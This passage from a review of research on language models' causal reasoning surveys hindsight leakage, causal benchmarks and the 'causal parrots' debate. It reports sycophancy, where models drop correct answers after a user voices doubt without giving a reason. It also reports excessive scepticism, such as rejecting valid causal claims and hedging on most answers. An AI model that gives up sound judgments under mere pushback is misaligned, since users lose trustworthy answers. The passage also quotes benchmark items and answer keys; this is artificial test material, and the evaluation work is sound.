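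A model that has never heard of the chain cannot leak the outcome from memory, but it may still write that the bankruptcy was bound to happen if the prompt discloses it. Leakage also does not show that a model is wrong about causes, since remembering that a chain failed is different from having a view about why.

Testing whether a model overstates how inevitable an outcome was requires some record of how uncertain the outcome was. Forecasts made at the time would be a good start. The human forecasters in Li and colleagues' comparison scored 0.232 on the older questions, only slightly better than someone who always answered 50%. If a model explained those outcomes as though anyone could have predicted them, the forecasts would be strong evidence that it was overstating their inevitability.

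### Ways around the memory

The cleanest solution is to run the usual hindsight experiment on events from after the model's cutoff. Few such events are available, especially when comparing several models, because every event has to come after the latest of their cutoffs. Published cutoffs also need a safety margin. Jia compared the official cutoffs of seven models with when they stopped recalling outcomes. Five stopped up to eight months early, but one continued for a month past its official date.

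Eliseev and Seleznev point out another drawback of recent events. The model's training data will also contain less about the months leading up to the event, so its forecasts may get worse for reasons unrelated to the missing outcome. Supplying background documents would help, as long as they were written before the event.

Another approach is to withhold information instead of asking the model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using decisions such as whether to approve a loan. They compared a model's answers with and without the applicant's race and gender in the prompt. For GPT-4.1, the average distance between these answers was 3.85 on a log-odds scale. Telling the model to answer as if it didn't know these details increased the distance to 9.24. But when the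 model could consult a copy of itself whose prompt left out these details, it usually adopted the copy's answer, and the distance shrank.

A fresh copy of the model still remembers famous events and may recognise them even with names and dates removed. GPT-5.5 named the right year for 100% of Jia's undated snapshots from before its cutoff, so it could recognise the period from the figures alone. To disguise an event that well known, a tester would have to change the figures too, which would make the event largely invented.

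If an event is invented, the model has no outcome to remember, and the tester can write several endings for the same case. But there is also no real outcome, so the tester can't score a forecast without building known probabilities into the case. An invented case can also resemble a real one too closely. Jia's false-date results suggest that if a case involves a fictional bank in the autumn of 2008, the model could use what it remembers about the financial crisis in its answer.

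Researchers have also built models whose training text stops at a chosen date. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. To check the cutoffs, they had every version complete a list of US presidents, and none correctly named one who took office after its cutoff. That is reassuring, but some versions also failed to name presidents who took office before it. The 2015 version, for example, did not name Barack Obama as the winner of the 2008 election.

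The main drawback is limited ability. An automated judge preferred ChronoGPT-Instruct's answers to those of a small chat model from 2024 in only 13–17% of comparisons, depending on the version. The small model was trained on about 31 times as much text. Testing a model this limited can't show how a leading model would explain an event missing from its training data.

Keeping later text out of the training data is also hard. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on nothing later than that year, and mentions another trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875. The second model still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google", which had got into its training data through the scans.

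Date-limited models are probably most useful for checking the results of larger ones. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) uses the 1999 version of ChronoGPT to investigate whether Llama 2's apparent success at predicting from old news depends on what it learned from later text. In a similar comparison using share prices, He and colleagues found that trading on their date-limited model's reading of the news earned 54% of the risk-adjusted return from trading on a stronger ordinary model's reading. They conclude that at least 54% of the apparent predictability is real. The rest could come from leakage or from the stronger model reading the news better.

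## Tests that present a correlation and ask for a cause

Tests built on invented data avoid outcome leakage, and the tester knows exactly what the data support. In the simplest case, a null contingency, the outcome is equally frequent with and without the supposed cause, so the data give no sign of an effect. These 200 patients are an example.

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
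| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

Psychologists measure the contingency as ΔP = P(recovery | pill) − P(recovery | no pill), which here is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. People who see such data one patient at a time often conclude that the pill works. They can easily forget that forty people recovered without it, as many as recovered with it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave this task to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, each listing 20 to 100 patients, whether each patient took a treatment and whether they recovered. Some treatments and diseases were invented and others were real, such as paracetamol for fever. The models rated the treatment from 0 ("non-effective") through 50 ("quite effective") to 100 ("totally effective"). GPT-4o mini gave an average rating of 76, Sonnet 41 and Gemini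 33.

Carro and colleagues treat any rating above 0 as a sign of bias, which is too strict. If 100 patients are split evenly between two groups and 40% of each group recover, the true difference in recovery rates could still be as large as 19 percentage points in either direction. The scale has no ratings for harmful treatments, so an unsure rater will average more than 0. It is also reasonable for a model to rate paracetamol as effective against fever, whatever a list of 60 patients suggests. Sonnet's median rating of 50 might have meant "don't know".

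None of this justifies a rating of 76, which is midway between "quite" and "totally" effective. Background knowledge doesn't explain it either, since ratings were no lower for the invented treatments. The three models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. A better test would include treatments that do work, to distinguish models that ignore the data, and so give 76 to a useless pill and a good one alike, from models that use the data but rate everything too high, giving the useless pill 76 and the good one 95.

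### Corr2Cause and CLadder

Two older benchmarks by Zhijing Jin and colleagues use questions with provable answers instead of rating scales. Corr2Cause, published in 2024, has about 400,000 items. Each item lists which variables correlate, and the model must judge whether a causal claim follows. For example, suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and there are no hidden variables. If C caused both A and B, or lay on a path between them, A and B would normally correlate too, so A and B must both be causes of C. Correlations can therefore reveal causation, given strong enough assumptions. Carro and colleagues report that the models Jin's team tested did little better than chance.

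CLadder (2023) has about 10,000 questions covering association, intervention and counterfactuals. Each question states which variables influence which and supplies the probabilities needed to calculate an answer. GPT-4 originally got 63% of the association questions right and 61% of the counterfactual ones. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, gave five models 500 of the intervention questions, half with the answer "yes" and half "no". Accuracy ranged from 52% for GPT-5.4 nano to 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

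Both benchmarks are good tests of formal reasoning, but they give the model information that people usually lack, such as a list of every relevant variable or a diagram of what influences what. The customer who asks about the shop supplies neither. A model could get every CLadder question right and still not notice when the diagram is missing. Because Corr2Cause mostly uses letters for its variables, it can't show whether a believable story would distract the model from the correlations.

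### Traps in raw data

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives models data instead of a diagram. Its benchmark, CausalPitfalls, covers 15 statistical challenges, with five simulated datasets of more than 500 rows for each. One is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses when the analyst splits the data into groups. Suppose young patients recover more often than old ones, and 90% of the patients who take a drug are young, compared with 10% of those who don't. The drug can then appear to help overall even if it lowers the recovery rate in both age groups.

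| Recovery rate | Took the drug | Did not take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Young patients | 80% | 90% |
| Old patients | 30% | 40% |
| All patients | 75% | 45% |

The drug lowers the recovery rate by ten points in both age groups but appears to raise it by thirty overall, because young people are more likely to take it and recover more often anyway. The example of shops on declining streets was a milder case, since splitting the shops into groups removed the gap without reversing it.

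Each challenge has five versions of its question. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder and asks whether the paradox is present, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. The best of the ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 61% of the available marks on the easiest versions and 18% on the hardest. So the model could often handle a problem that the question pointed out, but it seldom identified one without that help.

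Some of the failures were probably arithmetic errors, since it is hard to calculate a recovery rate by reading 500 rows. When o4-mini could write and run code, its score on the hardest questions rose to 33%, still far below the 57% it scored on the easiest ones with code, so better arithmetic did not make up for the missing hints. GPT-4o marked the answers, and on a sample of 150 its marks differed from those of human statisticians by an average of 11% of the maximum mark.

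Du and colleagues also ran a small experiment that comes closer than the main benchmark to separating evidence from story. They simulated data on a drink's effect on health and changed only its brand name. The models reached these conclusions:

| Brand name | What the data show | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
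| UltraSugar | Beneficial | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |
| HealthPlus | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

GPT-4o and Gemini judged the drink by its name, while Sonnet called it beneficial whatever the name or the data. A model can therefore resist a misleading name without using the evidence. All three models got two of the four cases right, so a single score would not show how they differed. The table has only four cases and the models are old, but the design is excellent.

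In another example, the models saw real success rates for Dutch research grants and had to say whether the rates showed a bias towards men. Every model Du and colleagues tested answered wrongly, either blaming the gaps on gender or invoking Simpson's paradox. A proper analysis finds no statistical evidence of bias in any discipline, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The models may have failed partly because of memory, since the data come from a 2015 study whose title states that gender contributes to funding success. A model could have repeated that conclusion without analysing the data.

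### Why a test needs valid claims

If the evidence in a test never supported the causal claim, a model could get full marks by answering "correlation is not causation" every time. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in part of the benchmark by including claims that the evidence does support. It has 5,147 short cases, from medicine and finance to sport and history. The valid claims rest on designs such as randomised trials and lotteries, and the invalid ones on errors such as confounding, biased selection and reverse causation.

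A typical invalid item describes a hospital where patients who receive Drug X die more often than those who don't. The drug usually goes to the sickest patients, after other treatments have failed. The claim is that Drug X raises mortality, and the right answer is "no", because how sick the patients were could explain the higher death rate.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) reports results on a 454-case subset called CausalT3. The table below shows scores on the subset's simplest items, with a last row added for a model that rejects everything.

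| Model | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 96% |
| A model that always says "no" | 0% | 100% |

Nearly all the differences are in the first column. Haiku did almost as well as GPT-4 Turbo on invalid claims, but it also rejected most of the valid ones. In one item, someone strikes a match, friction creates heat and the sulphur ignites. Haiku denied that striking the match caused it to light, calling the claim an oversimplification because the match also needed oxygen and still air. Those things were necessary too, but the strike was still a cause because the match would not have lit without it.

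The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. Chang calculates the uncertainty as if the models had judged 50 valid claims, which puts Haiku's true rate between 26% and 55%. But the paper's breakdown lists only 50 items of this kind, including the invalid ones. Geng and colleagues also print the Claude 3.5 Sonnet figures under the name Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is unclear which model rejected 40% of the valid claims.

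Many CausalT5k items test causal caution, which means withholding a causal claim when the evidence does not support one, and saying why. To get full credit, a model has to name the flaw, state what information is missing and decline to endorse the claim. In one case, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience. A model gets no credit for answering "More research is needed." A good answer would be to ask whether golfers of similar skill do better with that ball.

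On 1,000 items with traps, five models named the flaw in 77–91% of cases, but in about half of all cases they named it and then ignored it in their final answer. GPT-4o agreed that national wealth leads countries both to eat more chocolate and to win more Nobel prizes, but it still concluded that the evidence "weakly supports a positive relationship" between chocolate and prizes. That is true of the correlation but wrong as an answer to whether chocolate produces laureates.

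### Rung collapse

People often picture Pearl's three levels of causal question as a ladder, with association on the lowest rung. Rung collapse means answering a question about intervention with evidence that shows only association. Geng and colleagues measured rung collapse on 1,360 items in which a correlation suggests a causal claim but doesn't justify it. The table gives the share of these claims that each model accepted.

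| Model | Rung collapse |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.5% |

Newer models mostly did better, and even the worst model rejected more than 80% of the claims. These results give little support to the idea that language models generally confuse correlation with causation when a short passage contains enough information to tell them apart.

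But the right answer to all 1,360 items is "no", so a model can pass by rejecting everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.5% is less impressive if, as Chang reports, the model also rejected 40% of valid claims. Geng and colleagues also used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check items during construction and dropped or revised cases that failed the checks, which gave Claude an advantage on questions it had helped to select.

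The rates also depend on the prompt. When Chang and Geng reran Llama on 1,101 items with updated prompts, its rate fell from 15.1% to 3.8%. That drop is about as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Rung collapse is also only inferred from a wrong answer. A model might accept a claim because it misread the passage or because its training data included independent evidence for the claim. The problem is clearer in Chang and Geng's run of CLadder, where they count every error as rung collapse, even though the correct answer to half of the questions is "yes". Wrongly answering "no" to one of those questions is hardly a case of inferring a cause too readily.

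### Regression to the mean

Six of the 1,360 items defeated all six models, and two of them concern regression to the mean. This is the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one, because extreme results usually owe something to luck. If a measurement has the same average and spread in both years, and *r* is the correlation between them, then on average:

next year = average + *r* × (this year − average)

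Suppose shopping streets have average takings of 100, the worst street takes 60, and the correlation between one year's takings and the next, *r*, is 0.7. The worst street's expected takings next year are 100 + 0.7 × (60 − 100), or 72. A council that pedestrianises that street can therefore expect takings to rise by 12 even if the scheme has no effect. The council will probably credit the scheme, and a model given only the takings before and after may well do the same.

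The items the models got wrong reverse this setup. In one, a character correctly points out that regression to the mean could explain the apparent effect of a training programme. The models had to judge whether this reasoning established what had happened. It didn't, because nobody had compared the trainees with similar people who received no training, but all six models said "yes". GPT-5.2 also added a "ceiling effect" that the case never mentioned.

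The models treated a possible explanation as an established one, which is the same mistake as blaming the shop's closure on lost parking. Statistical explanations such as regression to the mean and confounding can also be plausible but unproven. A model that has learned to answer every causal claim with one of these terms may sound rigorous without having weighed any evidence. However, the prompt asked for a yes or no on whether the claim was valid, and some of the answers may have meant only that the character's warning was sound.

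The other four items that no model got right are about history, as are 33 of the 42 items that at least four models got wrong. One of the four claims that Germany caused its hyperinflation in the early 1920s by printing money to cover its deficits. All six models accepted this claim. The answer key marks it invalid because the passage doesn't compare Germany's policy with any alternative and so can't establish a single cause.

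I'd-rather-be-safe scepticism of this kind is what the benchmark penalises elsewhere.

The key marks the models wrong here for accepting a cause without considering other factors, even though Haiku was wrong to reject the match as a cause because other factors were also necessary. The claim isn't that printing money was the *only* cause, and economists can compare Germany with other countries that printed money on a large scale. The models' answer seems at least as defensible as the key's.

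Chang and Geng think three of the other history items should be reviewed, because most of the models gave strong causal arguments for claims that are marked wrong in the answer key. They suggest that up to 2% of all the labels could be wrong. That matters little for a model with a 17% error rate, but it could account for about half of GPT-5.2's errors and all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. They also suggest that history is hard because historians favour single causes in their narratives and nobody can rerun the events. Both explanations are plausible, but they also make the correct answers harder to establish.

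### When the evidence doesn't settle the answer

Counterfactual questions in the benchmark have a third option, "conditional", for cases where the answer depends on missing facts. One question is whether the Portland basketball team would have won six championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan, who won six with Chicago. The answer depends on teammates, coaching and injuries, so "conditional" is reasonable, though "probably not six" would be more informative.

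Other items show how hard it is to mark such answers. In one, Alice presses a button and a light turns on, and the model must decide whether the light would have stayed off if she hadn't pressed it. The answer key gives "conditional", because the passage leaves open whether anything else could have turned the light on. In another, Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps, and the model must decide whether the machine would have stayed silent otherwise. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" on the grounds that the machine might have a timer. Geng and colleagues mark this wrong as excessive hedging, while Chang describes the same scenario as deliberately underdetermined.

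According to Chang, GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time and rejected only 20% of the invalid counterfactuals, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Chang interprets this as paralysis in the face of uncertainty. Giving the same answer 92% of the time does suggest that the model wasn't distinguishing between cases very well, but the answer keys are so inconsistent that the size of the problem is uncertain. Most people would say that Bob's button *probably* caused the beep, and none of the three options expresses that. A test that asked for a probability would distinguish near certainty that the button caused the beep from complete uncertainty.

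### What happens when a user objects

A model may also abandon a correct judgment because the user seems unhappy with it. Chang tested two kinds of pressure on 304 questions about intervention. In the first, the user calls a flawed conclusion obvious, says colleagues agree with it, and asks whether the model agrees too. This had almost no effect on most of the models.

The second kind worked much better, although it contains no argument. Whether the model's answer is right or wrong, the user replies "I suspect your answer may not be accurate" and asks the model to rethink.

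| Model | Correct at first | Correct answers abandoned | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 12.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 37.9% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 75.2% | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 75.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 20.7% | 87.2% |

(Geng and colleagues again attribute the Sonnet row to Sonnet 4.5.) GPT-3.5 went from last to first because it corrected all of its wrong answers and kept most of its right ones. That probably doesn't mean it reasoned best. The models could answer only "valid" or "flawed", so changing the answer was the only visible way to act on the user's doubt.

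These results show that a model's first answer can be correct but unstable. They don't show that a plausible story changed the model's answer, because the user didn't offer one. A more relevant test would compare the model's responses to an objection that gives no reason, a believable but irrelevant story, and real new evidence, which is the only one of the three that should change the answer.

Chang and Geng tested two kinds of critique on 170 of GPT-4 Turbo's errors. A critique that named causal problems in the model's reasoning, without revealing the right answer, corrected 64% of them. A critique in similar form but without causal content corrected 38%. When they tried the causal critique on 50 answers that were already right, it overturned none. These results don't establish that the model was responding to good reasons, because the items come from the set in which every causal claim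 is invalid. A critique that finds fault with causal claims pushes the model towards "no", which is always correct there. Chang and Geng would have to try the critique on valid claims to find out whether it also leads models to reject those.

### Figures the model has to supply

The tests so far put the relevant facts in the prompt. The shop's former customer didn't supply any closure rates, so a model would have to look them up or recall them. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested how accurate such recalled knowledge is. They used ten large datasets on the US population, covering subjects such as income, health, drug use and crime. One question asks whether a person of a given age has ever used marijuana. They compared the survey results with the probabilities a model assigns to "yes" and "no", or with its answers when asked many times.

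The models performed poorly overall. Plečko and colleagues argue that this also limits causal reasoning, because correct causal assumptions must be applied to correct figures. In the shop example, with unconfounded closure rates of 30% on pedestrianised streets and 20% elsewhere, the probability of necessity is at least one third. If a model wrongly recalled the 20% as 28%, it would put the minimum at (0.30 − 0.28) / 0.30, or about 7%, even if its reasoning was perfect.

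Their result proves only that a model's causal answers aren't guaranteed to be right. Many everyday questions need only a rough idea of the figures, and a model with web access can look them up. But the prompts in CLadder and CausalT5k supply the facts, so a high score on either is no evidence that a model can answer the customer's question from memory.

### The limits of short items with one trap

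The Drug X item includes the fact that doctors give the drug to the sickest patients. Someone asking about a real drug may not know this or may not think to mention it. The model has to come up with the possible confounder itself and decide whether it is likely enough to matter. Du and colleagues' results suggest that this is much harder, since o4-mini's score fell by more than two thirds without the hints.

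Real cases can also involve several errors at once. Trade on the shop's street may have been falling already, the owner may have planned to leave, and the newspaper may have reported only the closures. The answer "confounding" identifies one possible problem but doesn't show how much of the gap confounding explains. A yes-or-no label gives that answer the same credit as one that acknowledges this limitation.

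Such items also make it hard to tell why a model accepted a claim. Two items may differ in both the strength of their evidence and the appeal of their story, and they usually differ in subject, length and wording too. If a model accepts more of the claims that come with good stories, the stories may be the reason, or those claims may have had better evidence. The comparison of two brand names avoids this problem because the data stay the same when the name changes. But a name only hints at a story, and people who ask why a shop closed usually give or receive a much fuller one.

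## Tests that present a story and ask for a cause

A story can lead a model to name a cause without providing evidence for it. The model may treat an earlier event as the cause of a later one, repeat a causal link that was common in its training data, or connect two statements because they share vocabulary. Researchers have tested all three possibilities. Most of them ask the model which event caused which *according to the text*, so it can answer correctly even if the text is untrue.

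### Stories told backwards

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, ran the main experiment on the order in which a story tells its events. They had language models invent events, linked the events into causal chains, and had the models write about 2,500 stories, one for each chain, that stated every link. As a check, researchers who hadn't seen the chains tried to reconstruct them from 100 of the stories and succeeded with 98.

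In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. A forward telling would start with the exhibition. The backward version starts with the fundraiser, which "was made possible because of" the wine tasting, and then explains that the tasting came about because the exhibition had drawn a sophisticated crowd. The causal links are the same in both, and the wording makes their direction clear.

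The models then answered questions about whether one event in a story had caused another. GPT-4o did very well on forwards stories and much worse on backwards ones, where it often treated the event mentioned first as the cause. Its accuracy on backwards stories also fell as the chains got longer. Asking it to reason step by step or giving it worked examples made little difference.

Yamin and colleagues asked the model for a causal graph that arranged all the events in the story into a chain. When they read the answers off the graph instead of asking the model, accuracy on backwards stories rose to match accuracy on forwards ones. The gain disappeared when they gave the model both the story and its graph and asked it the questions.

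Yamin and colleagues suspect that building the graph forces a model to follow the whole story, because every event needs a place in the chain. A model can answer a question about just two events by checking which comes first, and it returns to that shortcut when it is shown the story again. This is a conjecture, but it fits their other finding that the model's direct answers to backwards stories often contradicted its own graph.

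Part of the gain could come from how models interpret the word "cause". A model asked directly might take it to mean a direct cause, whereas reading answers off a chain automatically counts the exhibition as a cause of the fundraiser two steps later. This can't explain the whole gain, since the same ambiguity exists in stories told forwards and did little harm there. Graphs may also be less useful for harder questions. *From Document Layout to Causal Topology* (2026) reports that external constraints and written reasoning improved models' intermediate steps but not their deeper causal deductions.

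These models date from 2024, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-6 Luna, on working out when events in a narrative happened. GPT-6 Luna answered correctly for 44% of event pairs narrated in order and 28% of those narrated in reverse, and the other three models also did worse on reversed pairs. But reversed pairs can be harder for other reasons, such as the distance between the two sentences. One analysis that adjusted for distance and for which answer was correct found no clear effect of reversal in any model, while another that adjusted only for distance found an effect in three of the four. The questions were also about time, not causes, so the study can't show whether newer models would still get the fundraiser wrong.

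Grammar, as well as order, can affect which cause a model picks. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) used stories with a surprising ending and two possible causes. Models were more likely to pick the earlier cause if the story described it as still going on ("the owner was arguing with the landlord") than as finished ("the owner argued with the landlord"). People do the same, and this is partly reasonable, because an argument still going on when the shop closes is more likely to have caused the closure than one that ended years before.

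### Learning causes from sequence

*LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment, which trained versions of Llama 2 on thousands of sentences about the order of invented events, such as "event 12 preceded event 31". It then tested whether the models had inferred that one event caused the other.

When the training sentences always mentioned the earlier event first, the smallest model chose the causal link 93% of the time if the option read "event 12 causes event 31", but 2% of the time if it read "event 31 is caused by event 12". The two wordings mean the same thing, so the model had learned only which event to mention first. Larger versions did no better. Rewording as few as 10% of the training sentences to put the later event first made the models much less dependent on position.

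The models then made a more familiar mistake, the *post hoc* fallacy of inferring that an earlier event caused a later one. They did so more often than the 33% expected from guessing among three options, and the larger models did so more often than the smaller ones. But 33% is a low baseline, because one of the options was that the later event had caused the earlier one. A model that ruled this out and guessed between the other two would choose the causal link half the time.

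Training on sentences of the form "if event 12 had not happened, event 31 would not have happened" gave a more worrying result. These sentences come very close to stating what a cause is, yet the smallest Llama 2 model trained on them picked the right causal link only 29% of the time, slightly below chance, and the larger ones did no better than chance. Llama 2 is long out of date, and the experiment tested what models absorb from training text, not how they read a story in a prompt. It still suggests why the order in which a story mentions events might mislead models, if most of their training text mentions causes before effects.

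### When the story contradicts what the model knows

Yamin and colleagues also wrote stories that go against common knowledge. In one, a stressful job makes a worker lose sleep, which makes her unusually cheerful, which improves her thinking. In this story the stressful job did make her cheerful, but a model that answers from what it learned in training will say it did not.

The researchers repeated the test with causal chains from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims extracted from web pages. A model wrote new sentences for the links in some stories, and the researchers joined the original web sentences to make the others. The table gives the share of correct answers.

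| Story | Asked directly | Asked to reason step by step | Read off the model's graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences, no conflict with common knowledge | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| New sentences, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Web sentences, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Web sentences, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

The last column matters most because it shows that the model could extract the unusual links almost perfectly, so it had understood the stories. It failed to use that understanding when a direct question suggested a familiar answer.

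The figures for web sentences probably exaggerate the problem, because joining sentences from different pages can produce nonsense. One published example begins with tired workers having accidents in mines and factories. It then describes "these accidents" as the leading cause of injury in the country for people aged 1 to 34, which was presumably true of accidents in general but can't be true of accidents in mines. A model would be right to reject that chain. The stories with new sentences are more coherent, so incoherence is less likely to explain their drop of about 33 points.

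*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that removes most of the help a model could get from memory. It uses passages with known causes and effects, and keeps only the pairs that three strong models identified as causally linked when given the passage but not without it. Each of the 4,145 passages comes with three multiple-choice questions. In an example about a heart patient, the model has to say what caused the lack of blood to the heart, what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and whether finding the blockage sooner would have reduced the damage.

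| Model | What caused it | What an action would do | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 78% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 82% | 73% |

Some of the wrong options are facts that appear in the passage but have no causal link to the question. According to Li and colleagues, these options account for most of the errors in the first column. They are about the closest a reading test comes to the owner watching the door, a true detail that adds no evidence against the car ban. A score of 93% means strong models usually avoid these options, at least in passages of about 230 tokens (word fragments).

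The falling scores towards the right are harder to interpret. The passage often states the cause explicitly, whereas a model had to generate the answers about actions and alternatives, which people then checked. A short passage rarely settles what would have happened otherwise, so the questions themselves may explain some of the drop. Even questions about causes are harder when the texts are longer and less tidy. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) used academic writing, and the best model averaged 0.535 on a scale where 1 means finding every causal link and inventing none.

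Familiarity can also help a model reason about a text. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping the logic the same. All nine models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements. The largest drop was 15.7 points, for a small open model. The models rarely gave the answer that was right for the real article, so they weren't simply reciting it. The questions were not specifically about causes, but the result suggests a problem for tests that use invented cases to avoid outcome leakage. Some of a model's mistakes on the invented shop may come from unfamiliar material rather than a tendency to accept a plausible story.

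### Statements that sound related

The cerebellum coordinates movement and posture. The medulla controls coughing, sneezing and vomiting. Both statements about the brain are true, but neither explains the other.

In *CLEAR-3K*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2025) collected 3,008 pairs of statements from school materials and asked 21 open models whether the second statement in each pair explained the first. Both statements are true in 1,895 of the pairs, so a model can't reject those by spotting a factual error. The second statement explains the first in 1,177 of them and doesn't in the other 718.

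| Model | Real explanations accepted | Other pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 64% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 36% |

The smallest models rejected nearly everything, and the larger ones tended to accept too much. The best models scored 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, a quarter of the pairs are mathematical, with a theorem as the explanation, so the test measures a broader skill than recognising causes.

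Liu and colleagues attribute the errors to similar wording and meaning. They scored the similarity of the two statements in each pair and found that it was higher in pairs a model wrongly accepted than in pairs it correctly rejected, averaging 0.580 and 0.547 for Qwen3 14B. The gap is consistent across models but is less than half a standard deviation. Similarity is also a useful clue in this collection, since the published figures imply an average of about 0.586 for real explanations and 0.555 for the rest. The comparison shows only a correlation, and testing whether similar wording causes the errors would require rewording the pairs without changing the facts and checking whether the answers change.

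*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) is designed to make models fail if they judge questions by their wording. It pairs questions that sound alike but have opposite answers. For example, the answer to "Will an increase in umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season?" is no, because the monsoon causes both, but the answer to "Will the monsoon season cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams?" is yes. One question from each pair goes into the training data and the other into the test, so a model that copied the answer to the most similar training question would get every test question wrong.

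They tried several kinds of training on one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 1,000 test questions for each causal structure.

| Structure | No further training | Trained on answers only | Trained on reasoning steps and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event causes the other two | 53% | 52% | 89% |
| Each event causes the next | 61% | 64% | 69% |
| Two events cause the third | 63% | 66% | 86% |

The poor results in the middle column suggest that the model learned very little from training on answers alone, which hardly changed its scores. Wang and colleagues instead attribute these results to reliance on similar wording, but a model that relied on it heavily would score far below 50%. There was clearer evidence of sensitivity to wording when they added irrelevant text before the reasoning steps in training, which cut accuracy by an average of 16 points. The drop was only 9 points when they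 gradually stopped training the model to write those steps out. None of these results are evidence about leading models, which are vastly larger than the one tested.

### The dispute over "causal parrots"

These experiments arose from a disagreement about how much weight to give a model's correct causal answers. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested models on a wide range of causal tasks, including reasoning about what would have happened otherwise and identifying the necessary and sufficient causes of single events. Joshi and colleagues report that GPT-4 did better than all existing methods in those tests.

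Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjecture in *Causal Parrots* that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the answer appeared in its training text and repeating it was the best way to predict that text. For example, a person could work out from thermometer readings on many mountains that higher altitude causes lower temperatures, but a model can get the same fact from an encyclopedia.

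Language models may answer questions about interventions without having the evidence, by repeating other people's causal conclusions from their training text. Zečević and colleagues admit that they can't prove this conjecture. To do so, they would have to find the relevant facts in the training data and show that repeating them was the best answer by the standards of training, which they call arguably infeasible. They instead tested whether models answered causal questions correctly. On questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", three older models scored between 20% and 50%. GPT-4 scored 100%, though it may have seen the questions in training, since an earlier version of the paper was already public.

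Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the conjecture. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains of made-up things called "quab", "blaong" and "wahrg", whose effects no encyclopedia describes. GPT-4 may well have learned the *form* of the argument from text, but applying it to new material takes more than reciting facts.

The later experiments support parts of both positions. Joshi and colleagues concluded that models may infer little causal knowledge beyond what their training text states, as the conjecture predicts. GPT-4o also fell back on remembered links when stories contradicted common knowledge. But it could map those stories correctly when asked for a graph, and the strongest models in *METER* usually found causes they could not have named without the passage. Neither result fits a model that can only repeat its training text. *The Illusion of What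 If* (2026) still treats the question as open and calls for tests that examine the causal steps in an answer as well as its conclusion.

The strict version of the parrot claim therefore looks wrong, at least for current models reading a short text. A weaker version, that models prefer a remembered link when one is available, has good support. That preference is often harmless. A model that repeats the finding that smoking causes lung cancer is relying on decades of good evidence. The preference is a problem in the shop example, because no one has established why that shop closed and the model has only a general story about parking to repeat.

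### What a story can contribute

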